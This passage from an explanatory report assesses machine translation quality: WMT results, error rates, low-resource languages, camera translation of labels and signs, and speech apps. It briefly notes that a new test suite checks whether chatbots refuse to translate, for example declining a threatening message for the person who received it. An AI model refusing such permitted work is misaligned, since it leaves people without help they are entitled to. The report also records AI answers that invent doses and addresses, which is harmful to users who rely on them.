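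Neither ranking is a fully fair comparison, because the human translations cover only some of the languages and each system was scored on a different selection of texts. Kanojia and colleagues' own entry, PseudoRef, allows a fairer one. For each document, it used quality metrics to pick one of up to 26 machine translations. On the same segments, PseudoRef scored 5.7 points below human translations written from scratch, which were from English into Icelandic and Estonian and from Czech into German. It scored about 3.7 points below the average of six leading machines in those three language pairs. The human translators were therefore roughly two points ahead of the machines' average, or nearly four when averaging by document. This estimate is rough because the two comparisons don't use exactly the same segments, and the single best machine would come closer to the human translators.

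A year earlier, the human translation had led the best machine by 9.9 points in Icelandic and 4.3 in Estonian. Machines have probably narrowed the gap somewhat in these languages, even though the texts were harder. Russian and Chinese, where machines were already ahead, have no equivalent 2026 figure because those pairs had no human translation that year.

Most of the remaining human lead may come from speech. Human translations from scratch scored 83.4 on speech and 83.8 on everything else. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the six leading systems, averaged about 79 on speech and 84 on the rest (calculated from Kanojia and colleagues' figures). The language pairs differ, so this is suggestive at best. But it fits the 2025 explanation, since a person who watches the clip can recover from a bad transcript.

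Even the highest-scoring human translations had errors. Annotators marked 0.30 major errors per segment in translations from scratch, 0.36 in post-edited ones and 0.55 in PseudoRef's. Post-edited translations had fewer errors in total than translations from scratch (0.81 per segment compared with 1.22), but a larger share of those errors were major. Post-editors may be better at removing clumsy wording than at noticing a wrong meaning in a smooth draft, although the difference could also come from the languages or the annotators.

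These human scores also help explain why the AI judge FACET, in the previous section, ranked post-edited translations far above those written from scratch. Human annotators put both kinds far ahead of PseudoRef and by almost the same margin, 5.8 points for post-edited translations and 5.7 for those from scratch. FACET apparently penalises the freer choices of someone translating from scratch. An AI judge with that bias can still compare machines with each other, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether they have overtaken people.

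### Error rates on real-world texts

WMT scores are averages on deliberately hard texts. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* comes closer to showing how often an ordinary translation contains an error. Two AI judges listed the problems in translations of the 5,000 real-world texts mentioned in the previous section, 500 in each of ten fields. The results for the main Hy-MT3 model and its predecessor, both from 2026, are:

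| Share of translations | Hy-MT2 | Hy-MT3 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one accuracy problem | 56.0% | 31.8% |
| A terminology problem | 28.3% | 17.9% |
| An omission or addition | 21.2% | 5.5% |
| Poor overall (below 60 out of 100) | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Perfect score | 25.5% | 40.6% |

Nearly a third of the new model's translations have an accuracy problem, but only about one in 45 is poor overall. Many of the problems must be small, because 71% of the translations score 90 or more. The older model translated a person's name, Xia Yuyu, as "summer rains", an error that anyone who knew the story would spot at once. It also dropped the word "chippy" (bad-tempered) from a headline about an ice hockey match. Readers of the Chinese version couldn't notice that omission, but it probably wouldn't matter to them.

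The test included no human translations, so it can't show whether a professional would do better. One of the two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also one of the models tested, and it got the highest average score, 94.2, when it was allowed to reason before answering. Kanojia and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges prefer their own output to equally good output from other models, so its first place may partly reflect this bias.

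Medical and legal texts scored no lower than everyday ones. These are the average scores for Hy-MT3 and three leading general models:

| Field | Hy-MT3 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 92.6 | 93.7 | 93.4 | 91.8 |
| Medical | 92.3 | 93.3 | 92.0 | 92.2 |
| Sports | 90.2 | 93.7 | 93.0 | 91.0 |
| Life and social | 89.9 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 89.9 |

High-stakes fields aren't necessarily harder to translate, at least on average. A plausible explanation, which Tencent didn't test, is that medical and legal writing tends to use complete sentences and terms with established equivalents, while everyday messages are full of slang, jokes and references that only the sender and recipient understand. The pattern also depends on the model, since medicine was Hy-MT2's worst of the ten fields, at 81.3.

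In the expected-harm formula from the first section, this means the extra danger of a medical translation comes mainly from how much harm an error would do and how likely it is to go unnoticed.

### Low-resource languages

A model learns which words go together from its training text. For German, that text contains almost every common word in thousands of contexts, often next to a translation. For a low-resource language, a word may appear only a few times or never, so the model has to rely on patterns from other languages. This works for vocabulary and grammar that the languages share, but it can also make the output too much like a related language with more training text.

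Sometimes the whole translation comes out in a neighbouring country's language. When Kanojia and colleagues used quality metrics to pick the best of their machine translations, 54 of the 198 picks for Kazakh were in the wrong language, nearly all of them Russian. For Belarusian it was 63 of 198, mostly Ukrainian, and for Armenian 14 of 198. Kazakh and Armenian aren't closely related to Russian, and Armenian has its own alphabet, but far more Russian text exists for training. The metrics made the problem worse by scoring fluent Russian above correct Kazakh. The error is much rarer with a single good system. The best commercial model in the experiment produced the wrong language in 24 of 3,277 documents, and the best open model did so in 116.

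A Kazakh speaker would immediately notice that a translation was in Russian, but an English speaker sending it to a Kazakh landlord might not. Mixtures of languages are harder to spot. Kocmi and colleagues found Hindi in some translations into Marathi, which uses the same script. Some systems asked for Serbian in Cyrillic wrote almost entirely in Latin letters, which most Serbian readers can read.

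WMT25 included two low-resource languages, with opposite results. Gemini's translation into Bhojpuri, which tens of millions of people speak in India and Nepal, scored 94.9, and the human translation scored 92.6. Bhojpuri is closely related to Hindi and uses the same script, which probably helps a model that is good at Hindi. Scores varied widely between systems, though. Google's smaller Gemma 3 scored 56.0, and Shy-hunyuan-MT, which beat the human translation in seven other pairs, scored 1.7.

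Gemini scored 9.8 for translation into Maasai, a language spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, but the professional translation scored only 9.6. Kocmi and colleagues call the machine output largely unusable and report that systems often wrote Swahili instead. Either the professional translation was also very bad or the annotators rejected nearly everything, perhaps because they expected a different dialect or spelling. The annotators also hardly agreed with each other (their scores had a correlation of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for Bhojpuri). With both scores so low, the Maasai result can't show how far machines are behind people.

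Newer models do much better on the languages that developers have tests for. *Hy-MT3* compares scores for translation between English and 31 larger languages, between English and 64 low-resource ones, and between Mandarin and five other languages or varieties used in China: Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian in the traditional script, Kazakh in Arabic script, and Cantonese. AI judges again gave the scores:

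| Model | Larger languages | Low-resource | Five used in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 | 92.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 90.6 |
| Hy-MT3 (30B) | 94.8 | 92.7 | 83.9 |
| Hy-MT2 (30B) | 92.1 | 67.8 | 79.5 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 4 E2B (small open model) | 84.9 | 59.1 | 26.8 |

The strongest models score nearly as well on low-resource languages as on larger ones in this test, but small models still score much worse on them, which matters to people who translate offline on a phone. That gap can close quickly when a developer works on it. When Tencent expanded its models from 38 languages to 102 between Hy-MT2 and Hy-MT3, the 7-billion-parameter version's score on the 64 low-resource languages rose from 38.8 to 90.4.

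Results are likely to be worse in practice. The test sentences for the first two columns have been public since 2022, so models may have been trained on them. AI judges are also least reliable in their weakest languages. A second AI scoring method gave GPT-6.1 Sol 91.8 on the larger languages, close to the first method's score, but 71.8 on the five used in China, 20 points lower. The FACET rankings for Ladin, a small language of the Italian Alps, look even stranger. They put GPT OSS 120B first, though its average rank across all languages is 18, and the human translation fifteenth.

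Average scores tend to leave out the smallest languages. Tencent excluded Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi from its WMT26 results. Its 102 languages are a small fraction of the roughly 7,000 that people speak, and most of the rest have no translation test.

### Gender, idiom, terminology and non-standard writing

WMT also invites researchers to contribute test suites, sets of texts designed to expose one kind of error. Kocmi and colleagues summarise six from 2025. The models tested are now at least a generation old, so error rates have probably fallen, but the suites are still a useful guide to which errors to check for.

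One test suite examines how systems choose the writer's gender in first-person text. "I was disappointed" doesn't reveal the writer's sex in English, but Russian and Serbian usually require a masculine or feminine form. The researchers had systems translate 1,000 Amazon reviews into each language and scored the results from −100 (all feminine) to 100 (all masculine). Most systems favoured the masculine, and none had an overall feminine bias. The seven systems per language that scored between −10 and 10 still chose the writer's gender largely according to the product, but their biases in different categories cancelled out. A woman who translates her own reviews could therefore get masculine forms for one product and feminine forms for another, and she wouldn't know unless she could read the target language.

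An English-to-Russian test suite covers 55 linguistic phenomena, using problems like those in university courses for translators. The best systems often rephrased naturally where older ones translated word for word. But overly rigid translations of set phrases, English word order and misused verb forms were still common, much as in beginners' work. Idioms are hard for the same reason, since the translator has to convey the meaning without translating the words literally.

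Two test suites measure how well systems translate specialised terms from English to Icelandic. Current systems had considerable trouble with the first, which has 971 uses of such terms in 300 passages about football, basketball, chess, gymnastics and golf. On the second, which uses terms from European Economic Area regulations, an online translation service that hadn't made the shortlist for human scoring came first, Gemini came third and GPT-4.1 came tenth. The best general translator therefore isn't necessarily the best for a particular vocabulary. Companies and public bodies can reduce the problem by giving the system a glossary, but casual users rarely have one.

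The largest suite consists of Reddit posts with misspellings, missing vowels, acronyms and stretched words such as "mooooorreeee". Systems handled these very differently. Some tidied the text, while others tried to keep its tone. It is hard to say which did best, because the suite relied on the metric COMETKiwi, which gave some systems better scores for copying a stretched English word instead of translating it. Human annotators ranked Gemini first for Russian, but it came thirteenth on this suite, which may be due more to the metric than to the quality of its translations.

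Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists new test suites for the 2026 conference on Korean grammar, gendered occupations in Turkish, and legal terms in different varieties of German. Another suite checks whether models refuse to translate a text or add material of their own. Older translation software could not refuse, but a chatbot trained to decline harmful requests may also decline to translate a threatening message for the person who received it.

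## Reading signs, labels and menus with a phone camera

An app has to read a sign before it can translate it, and if it misreads a word, the translation will be wrong even if the translation step works perfectly. Tests on typed text leave out this source of error. Apps use one of two designs. The older one uses optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the text in a photo into machine-readable text, then translates that text. The newer one gives the photo to a single AI model, which writes the translation directly.

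A small medicine label, used as an example in the image translation test *VISTA-Bench* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), shows how both designs work. The label is in English, for a steroid mouth paste made in Thailand. It gives the quantity (5 grams), the name (Trinolone Oral Paste), the ingredient (Triamcinolone Acetonide in Dental Paste), the manufacturer, the town and a logo. Suppose a French speaker photographs it. The errors described below are illustrations, not recorded results.

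### OCR first, then translation

An OCR program looks for the parts of the photo that contain text and draws a box around each. It converts each box into characters, then groups the boxes into phrases and puts them in reading order. A translation model translates each phrase into French. Many apps then paint the French over the original text.

On a curved package such as a tube, letters near the edge look narrower, and the program may miss them or misread a digit such as 5. Pale print on a shiny surface can cause the same errors. In a test of two reading aids for blind people, cited in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), the aids recognised every word in flat print such as magazines, but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

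The ingredient line may also wrap round the tube, so that "Dental Paste" ends up in its own OCR box. Translated separately, it could easily become *dentifrice*, or toothpaste, which is correct French but names the wrong product. OCR routinely splits lines like this. In preparing 48,884 training images for *PATIMT-Bench*, Zhuang, Li and colleagues (2025) merged 1.3 million OCR boxes into about 417,000, which means a connected block of text had been split into roughly three pieces on average.

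Mixed scripts also cause errors. A program set up for Latin letters can misread the Russian РЕСТОРАН (restaurant) as PECTOPAH, because every letter in it has a Latin lookalike.

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Multilingual Vision-Language Translation*, ran PaddleOCR, a free text-recognition program, on 630 product images from the Chinese shopping site Taobao and corrected the output by hand. PaddleOCR read 49.1% of sentences correctly, but only 7.9% of images had no errors. About two-thirds of the errors were text that wasn't in the image. The researchers had chosen images with decorative fonts, mixed languages and busy backgrounds, so a plain street sign should be easier to read.

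The translation model can correct some OCR errors. If OCR returns "0ral paste" with a zero, a language model will probably still translate it as "oral paste". But if OCR misreads "5 grams" as "6 grams", the model can't correct it, because both amounts are plausible and the model never receives the photo.

### A single model that reads and translates

In the newer design, an image encoder converts the photo into numbers that a language model can process together with the user's request. The model then writes the translation as it does for typed text. It can use the shape of the package and the position of the lines as context, so it is more likely to treat "Dental Paste" as part of the ingredient line instead of translating it as toothpaste.

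The same process can produce invented text. The model combines what is in the photo with what its training data make likely, and it relies more on the training data when the print is harder to read. Triamcinolone mouth paste commonly has a strength of 0.1%, so a model could add "0.1%" to a label that gives no strength. This kind of error is harder to notice than a failed OCR reading, which often looks like gibberish, because the invented text looks like part of a real label.

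Wang and colleagues compared the two designs on three older collections of images, scoring each system by the average of three automatic metrics. Single models scored between 49.6 and 59.4, and OCR-first systems between 53.8 and 58.1. Wang and colleagues attribute the single models' wider range to misread or invented text. Developers can also combine the designs. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 57.0 with the photo alone and 57.8 with both the photo and the OCR text. A text-only model from the same family scored 54.0 with the OCR text alone.

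Single models were also poor at locating text in an image, which matters when an app paints the translation over the photo. On a menu, a misplaced translation can end up next to the wrong price. Zhuang and colleagues measured how far the models' text boxes overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. For English images, GPT-4o scored 0.07 and a simple OCR pipeline scored 0.22. Further training helped, raising the score of a model with only 3 billion parameters from 0.07 to 0.46.

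### VISTA-Bench

All of those models are from 2025 or earlier. *VISTA-Bench*, from September 2026, tests newer ones on 2,228 images in 22 languages, with translations into the other languages in the set. The images cover more than 100 everyday situations across ten domains, such as printed menus under dining and road signs under transport.

To build the test, Lv and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol transcribe and group the text in the images, and people then corrected the results. Across ten widely used languages, an average of 42.7% of images needed at least one correction to the wording or grouping. So even a strong recent model often makes mistakes reading images, though many may be small.

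Each image has its own rubric, a list of criteria that a translation should meet. A criterion lists required meanings, acceptable variants and forbidden errors. An AI judge checks each item, and the criterion's score is the share of required meanings that the translation conveys, or zero if it contains a forbidden error. Core criteria have a weight of 3, supporting ones 2 and minor ones 1:

translation score = 100 × (sum of weight × criterion score) / (sum of weights)

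The medicine label has three translation criteria. The quantity, ingredient and type of product together form a core criterion, while the manufacturer's name and readable wording are supporting criteria. A translation that calls the paste toothpaste but is otherwise perfect scores:

100 × (3×0 + 2×1 + 2×1) / 7 ≈ 57

A label scores 71 if its only error is the wrong manufacturer, and 57 if it describes the wrong kind of product. The weights give the more dangerous error a lower score, which the MQM formula doesn't always do, but 57 is still a middling score for that error.

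These are the translation scores for five models that read the images themselves. The last column shows Hy-MT2, a text-only translator that received text people had already corrected and grouped.

| Domain | GPT-6 Astra | Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 E4B | Hy-MT2, given the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 77.6 | 75.1 | 74.2 | 61.1 | 19.5 | 72.8 |
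| Transport | 73.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 | 56.8 | 20.6 | 72.8 |
| Dining | 76.0 | 73.5 | 75.6 | 55.6 | 12.5 | 71.1 |
| Products | 76.1 | 75.7 | 74.6 | 60.2 | 17.1 | 78.0 |
| Tourism | 77.0 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 63.2 | 23.6 | 75.7 |
| Health care | 77.0 | 77.6 | 79.5 | 68.8 | 23.9 | 81.7 |
| Safety | 83.7 | 81.9 | 79.1 | 67.6 | 27.7 | 75.4 |
| Social media | 81.6 | 77.5 | 72.6 | 63.2 | 23.5 | 68.1 |
| Publications | 80.2 | 78.4 | 76.3 | 67.3 | 17.7 | 75.2 |
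| Finance | 79.7 | 80.2 | 78.4 | 65.6 | 15.8 | 64.6 |
| Public services | 79.2 | 78.9 | 78.2 | 68.5 | 30.8 | 76.2 |

The other image-reading models scored 72.7 (Qwen3.8 Max), 71.6 (Muse Spark 1.3), 69.4 (Claude Sonnet 5), 61.0 (DeepSeek Flash), 55.9 (GPT-5.6 Luna), 55.3 (GLM-5.3 Flash) and 30.0 (GLM-4.1V 9B).

Gemma 4 E4B, a model small enough to run on a phone, scored only 19.5. An older Gemma model of similar size scored 56.0 when it received the text, so the main problem for small models seems to be reading the text rather than translating it.

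Scores also depend heavily on the source language. Lv and colleagues report results by language for six models, all of which did worst on Burmese, with scores from 22.9 to 51.2 (GPT-6 Astra). In *ImgMT*, Uramová, Petrov and colleagues (2026) also found that language and writing system made a large difference, using maps, diagrams and infographics in 129 languages.

Lv and colleagues checked the AI judges against human annotators who used the same rubrics to score four models' translations of 440 images. Both ranked the models in the same order, but the AI judges' scores were about two points too high on average. The results for some languages are less certain because the team couldn't find fluent reviewers for every language. No professional translator took the test, so its results can't show how far the models are from human quality.

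### Why OCR-first scores are lower

Tencent's *Hy-MT3* reports results for the OCR-first design on the same benchmark. PaddleOCR extracted the text from the photos, and each model translated it without seeing them. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.0, Hy-MT3 45.7 and GLM-5.3 42.8, all far below the 77.6 that GPT-6 Astra scored by reading the photos itself. On clean sentences in 33 languages, GPT-6.1 Sol averages 93 to 95, depending on the language pairs.

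Tencent's own models help show why points are lost. Hy-MT2 averages between 88 and 92 on clean sentences but scored 72.8 on *VISTA-Bench* when people supplied the text. Hy-MT3 is a better translator, but it scored only 45.7 when PaddleOCR supplied the text. Harder material and stricter scoring therefore seem to lower the score by 15 to 19 points, and reading errors by at least another 27. This is a rough estimate, because the clean-text scores use a different grading scheme and the averages are calculated slightly differently.

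The harder material includes names, abbreviations and fragments, with few full sentences to provide context. The scoring is stricter because one forbidden error loses all credit for a criterion. The average also gives rare language pairs such as Burmese to Czech the same weight as common ones. No translator can restore a line that the OCR program dropped.

A score of 52 means that translations met, on average, about half of the weighted requirements, not that 48% of signs came out wrong. A better OCR program would raise the scores, and commercial apps may not use PaddleOCR. The OCR-first design may still be better for small models. A translator with 2 billion parameters scored 33.4 with PaddleOCR's text, while the larger Gemma 4 E4B scored 19.5 from the photos.

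### Photographed pages

Letters, forms and other full pages add the problem of layout. *DocPTBench* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same documents as plain text, as clean page images and as photos. The photos, 981 simulated and 400 real, included shadows, folds, blur and tilted pages. The table shows BLEU scores for Chinese to English. BLEU measures how much of the wording matches a human-checked translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

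| Model | Plain text | Clean page image | Photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 38.0 | 32.9 |
| Doubao 1.6 Vision | 46.2 | 34.3 | 26.9 |
| Kimi-VL | 60.8 | 32.1 | 9.2 |

All three models lost more points going from plain text to a clean image than from the clean image to the photo, so a sharp picture doesn't solve the whole problem. Du and colleagues point to reading errors, graphics that interfere with the text, and misread layout, such as columns read in the wrong order.

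Specialised document-reading software loses the most accuracy when it works from photos. On English pages, the error score of one such program, PaddleOCR-VL, rose from 10.5 to 37.5 when the pages were photographed, while Gemini's rose only from 14.8 to 18.2. Software that digitally flattened the page recovered much of the loss, cutting another program's error score from 54.4 to 22.1, compared with 13.4 for the clean original. It couldn't repair blur or bad lighting. Users can get some of this benefit by pressing the page flat and holding the phone parallel to it.

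Some small models copied out the page in the original language instead of translating it, an error users would notice at once. In one example from Du and colleagues, asking the model to transcribe the text before translating it fixed the problem. Transcribing first also raised Gemini's score on clean Chinese pages from 38.0 to 42.8. It also lets users compare the transcript with the page character by character, even if they don't understand the language.

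### Why signs and menus usually work anyway

Most signs use a small stock of phrases, such as "exit", "no parking" and "mind the step", which occur many times in a model's training data. A sign with a single phrase also has no lines to put in order. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) tested this simple case with 264 photos that each contained one piece of English text. The largest model read the photos directly, without separate text-recognition software, and translated the text into German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Its average error score was 1.58, on a scale where 0 is best and 25 is worst. All five languages have plenty of training text, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would translate a sign in Burmese.

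Travelers can often use their surroundings to confirm or correct a translation, such as the handle on a door, the ticket desk in a museum, or the price next to a dish, which helps to distinguish a starter from a main course. If the app translates a dessert as "burned cream", the diner can look at the next table or ask the waiter. A second photo from another angle is easy to take, and if the two translations disagree, at least one is wrong, though both could be wrong even if they agree, because the same model can make the same mistake twice.

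Translating menus is low-risk mainly because most mistakes do little harm, such as a diner getting a different soup than expected. Menus aren't especially easy to translate. GPT-6 Astra's score for dining is slightly below its overall average, perhaps because dish names often depend on local knowledge.

### Street signs, transport notices and place names

For navigation, an app should usually keep place names as written, or spell them in the reader's alphabet and show the original beside them. "East Station" is an accurate translation of Berlin's *Ostbahnhof*, but a traveller won't find that name on the departure board. For the medicine label, the rubric accepts various spellings of the town's name, Wang Noi. This is reasonable for grading a translation, but a traveller needs the spelling on the ticket or the map.

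All seven closed models in *VISTA-Bench* scored lowest on transport. For translations into English, GPT-6 Astra scored 71.7 on transport and 79.5 on dining. The difficulty is probably in reading the images, because when people supplied the text, Hy-MT2 scored about the same on transport as it did overall. Lv and colleagues don't explain the result, but timetables with footnotes and signs photographed from a distance are plausible causes.

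A misread street name is usually easy to notice, because the phone's map shows where the user is and the next corner has another sign. A mistake is harder to notice in a notice saying that the last bus leaves at 22:10 except on Sundays. If the app drops the exception, the translation still makes sense, and the traveller discovers the error only when the bus doesn't come. This normally means a taxi fare or a wait, but the consequences are worse if the notice is about the last ferry or a closed mountain road. Travellers can check times on the operator's website, where the app doesn't have to read the text from a photo.

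None of these benchmarks measured whether people who relied on the translations reached the right place. A high score for translated signs is therefore only indirect evidence that an app helps people navigate.

### Allergens, doses and chemical warnings

On some labels, one word or number determines whether the product is safe. *VISTA-Bench* covers products, health care and safety, but it doesn't report separate scores for allergens, doses or chemical warnings. A PubMed search for direct tests of allergen-label translation found none, though one search may have missed some. The evidence below is therefore indirect.

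If a translated label mentions peanuts, that is a good reason to avoid the product. If it doesn't, the product may contain none, or the app may have missed the word. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one product in ten contains peanuts and that the app misses the word 5% of the time but never invents it. If the translation doesn't mention peanuts, the chance that the product contains them is:

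(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.0055

This is about one in 180. If a crumpled wrapper or poor light raises the miss rate to 25%, it is about one in 37. Either figure is too high for someone with a severe allergy. Ingredient lists are also hard to photograph because the print is often tiny and wraps round the package. It is safer to get the local word for the allergen from a reliable source beforehand and look for it on the package, but this only works if the shopper knows all the forms the word can take. Otherwise, the shopper needs someone who reads the language, or a different product.

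Numbers rarely need translating, but the app still has to read doses correctly. A misread digit produces another plausible dose, so the error is hard for either the translation model or the patient to detect. Medicine names carry a similar risk. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) describes an app that reads handwritten prescriptions in Bangladesh. It accepted wrong readings for two of 89 test lines, including one that turned Napa, a paracetamol syrup, into morphine. For less certain readings, the app asked the user to confirm its guess. The study's author wrongly confirmed one, accepting the muscle relaxant dantrolene for a line that named the painkiller ketorolac. Handwriting is harder to read than print, and the test didn't involve translation, but it shows that a confirmation step can fail even when the person can see the original.

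International hazard symbols on chemical products warn of some dangers without words. The symbol for corrosive substances, for example, shows liquid eating into a hand and a metal surface. But instructions such as "do not mix with bleach" or "dilute before use" may appear only in words, and a translation that drops the "not" from the first reverses its meaning.

The packaging of all these products is worth keeping, because a pharmacist or poison centre can use the original name and ingredients even if the translation was wrong.

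### When the user can't check the image

Blind and low-vision people use AI to read labels, usually in their own language. Their experience is the closest available evidence on what happens when people rely on AI to read a label they can't read themselves. A sighted traveller can see whether a photo is blurred, but can't easily tell whether the app has read an unfamiliar script correctly.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues had 20 blind and low-vision people use a photo app based on GPT-4o for two weeks. The participants made 551 diary entries and asked 626 follow-up questions, some about medicines, doses and allergens. The app's first descriptions of the photos averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but it answered 22.2% of the follow-up questions incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8%. For questions about text and graphics, 34.6% of answers contained invented content, such as a wrong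 address, a wrong cooking time or a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. They were experienced users of such tools, so inexperience doesn't explain their trust. A good first description may have made the later answers seem more reliable than they were. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones probably make fewer of these errors.

Photo quality explains part of the problem. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 1,859 photos of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model identified 98% of products correctly in good photos and 75% in photos with a flaw such as blur, rotation or bad framing. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 69% on photos with several flaws. Rounded cans and nutrition panels were especially hard. Identifying a can of soup is easier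 than reading its ingredients, so these figures probably overstate how well the models would find an allergen.

Such flaws are common in real use. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 265 photos of medicine packages taken by blind people, in which only 46% were legible. Benchmarks can miss this problem. Annotators for *MMTIT-Bench* (2026), which covers menus, posters and receipts in 14 languages, checked that the text in each image was clear. Sighted travellers can usually take better photos than blind users, but they also encounter dim restaurants and shiny packaging.

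Users also miss many of the errors. In another study that Garg and colleagues cite, blind participants noticed only half of a program's mistakes in identifying food products, even after several attempts. People can get help from trained visual interpreters or sighted volunteers through services such as Aira and Be My Eyes, respectively. But Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people, and more than half said they would use only AI when privacy mattered most. Medicine labels can be private, so people may not ask anyone else to check the labels on which a mistake could do the most harm.

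## Talking with someone through a translation app

Translation software has more chances to go wrong with speech than with clean text, and speech was the hardest text type at WMT in 2025. But people talking through an app can correct many of its mistakes on the spot, because a puzzled look, an answer to the wrong question or a request to repeat can reveal a misunderstanding. A system that would be unsafe for a printed notice, which readers can't question, may therefore be good enough for a chat.

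### From speech to text and back to speech

Most commercial speech translation uses a chain of programs, which engineers call a cascade. A speech recogniser turns speech into text, a translation model translates the text, and a speech synthesiser reads the translation aloud.

Suppose an English-speaking traveller in Lisbon asks a phone, "How do I get to 15 Rua da Prata?" and its speech recogniser writes, "How do I get to 50 Rua da Praia?" The recogniser looks for the words that best fit the sound. "Fifteen" and "fifty" differ mainly in stress and a final consonant, which a passing tram can drown out. *Prata* (silver) is one sound away from *praia* (beach).

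The translation model receives only that text. Since 50 is a plausible house number and Rua da Praia a plausible street, the model produces a correct Portuguese question about the wrong address, which the synthesiser reads out in a clear native accent. If the traveller had asked in poor Portuguese, the passer-by would have known to double-check the address, but they have no reason to when the voice sounds fluent.

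Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, recorded similar errors in commercial products translating English into Chinese. When an interviewee mentioned "engineering leads" at a company, one product transcribed the phrase as "engineering leaks" and misplaced a sentence break. Its Chinese translation contained a statement that engineering information had leaked and a question about who had done it. Products can also mistranslate words they recognize correctly. When the same speaker described AI progress as a constant march, four of the five products translated "march" as the month, a mistake none of the 26 human interpreters made.

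### Models that translate speech directly

Newer models can translate speech without first transcribing it. An audio encoder converts the speech into numbers that a language model can process, and the language model produces the translation. Some of these models produce text and others produce speech. They can use information that a transcript loses, such as the rising tone that turns "you're leaving" into a question. They can still confuse 15 with 50, because the two numbers sound similar.

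So far, direct systems haven't proved clearly more accurate than cascades. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models that accept speech with 12 cascades and four older direct systems. The tests covered 13 language pairs and included noise, accents and hesitant speech. Cascades were the most reliable overall, although the newest speech-capable language models matched or beat them in various settings. The study tested only models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial ones. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) reports that cascades handled hesitant English speech much better, even compared with commercial audio models.

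Many apps show users a transcript of their own words, which is the easiest part of the process for them to check because it is in their own language. A traveller who sees that the app has misheard an address as "50 Rua da Praia" can repeat the question. This check is weaker with a direct model, which translates speech without working from a transcript. Ding points out that a transcript on the screen doesn't prove that the system translated from it, so the transcript could be right and the translation wrong.

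### Waiting for context or answering quickly

A turn-by-turn app waits until the speaker has finished before translating. This gives it the whole sentence to work with, but a ten-second question then takes about another ten seconds to play back. A continuous app starts translating while the person is still talking, which saves time, but it has to choose words before the sentence is complete.

An app that translates while someone is still speaking may have to wait for a word that English needs earlier in the sentence. In the German *Ich habe den Bus um acht verpasst* ("I missed the eight o'clock bus"), *verpasst* ("missed") comes last, and until then the speaker might have taken the bus. Speakers also change their minds, as in "turn left at the bank, sorry, at the post office". An app that shows text can revise it, but one that has already said "at the bank" aloud has to correct itself, or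 the listener may not know which landmark is right.

*Babelfish* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to teach a model when to wait for more speech before translating. The team, which includes researchers at the earbud maker Timekettle, started with finished translations. They used a language model to calculate each token's probability as they added audio in steps of 0.32 seconds. The training data held each token back until its probability had reached at least 37% of its value with the full recording and every earlier token was ready too. In one example, the Chinese for "this made him" was ready after 1.28 seconds. A later token's probability rose from about 0.03% after 1.6 seconds to 58% after 1.92 seconds.

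Babelfish produces text with an average delay of 1.74 seconds from English to Chinese and 2.08 seconds from Chinese to English, not counting computing time. Deng and colleagues measured longer delays for four commercial services, but those delays included time on the network and the companies' servers, so the comparison favours Babelfish. Research competitions also exclude computing time from their delay limits. *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2026) gives the limits for one 2026 contest as 2 seconds in the low-delay category and 4 seconds in the other.

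Spoken output can take much longer. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) reports that Seed LiveInterpret 2.0, a commercial system, ran 5.3 seconds behind the speaker when translating English conference talks into Chinese, 7.9 seconds behind in German and 9.4 in Japanese. If the speaker talks at 150 words a minute, a 9.4-second delay puts the listener more than 20 words behind.

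Waiting longer doesn't guarantee a much better translation. For Japanese, the faster SeamlessStreaming had a delay of 2.4 seconds and scored 42.9 for quality, compared with 45.5 for Seed. These are different models, so the delay isn't the only reason for the difference. Language mattered far more. Seed scored 85.4 in German on the same talks. Scores don't compare exactly across languages, but a 40-point gap probably reflects a real difference.

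### What phones and earbuds offer

Google Translate now offers continuous spoken translation in more than 70 languages through any headphones. Android users can also listen by holding the phone to their ear. According to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, the model stays a few seconds behind the speaker and keeps their intonation, pace and pitch. Google says the model copes with loud places, but Google Cloud's developer documentation, *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, says that strong background chatter or people talking over each other can make translations ambiguous.

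Apple's Live Translation needs recent AirPods and an iPhone 15 Pro or later. Users download both languages beforehand, and the phone does all the processing, according to Apple's *Translate in-person conversations with AirPods*. The wearer hears the other person's words in translation, then replies by showing the screen or playing the translation through the phone's speaker. If both people have supported AirPods, each can hear the other in translation. Apple recommends using the phone's microphone in noisy places. Its general guide, *Use Live Translation on iPhone*, tells users to check important information for accuracy.

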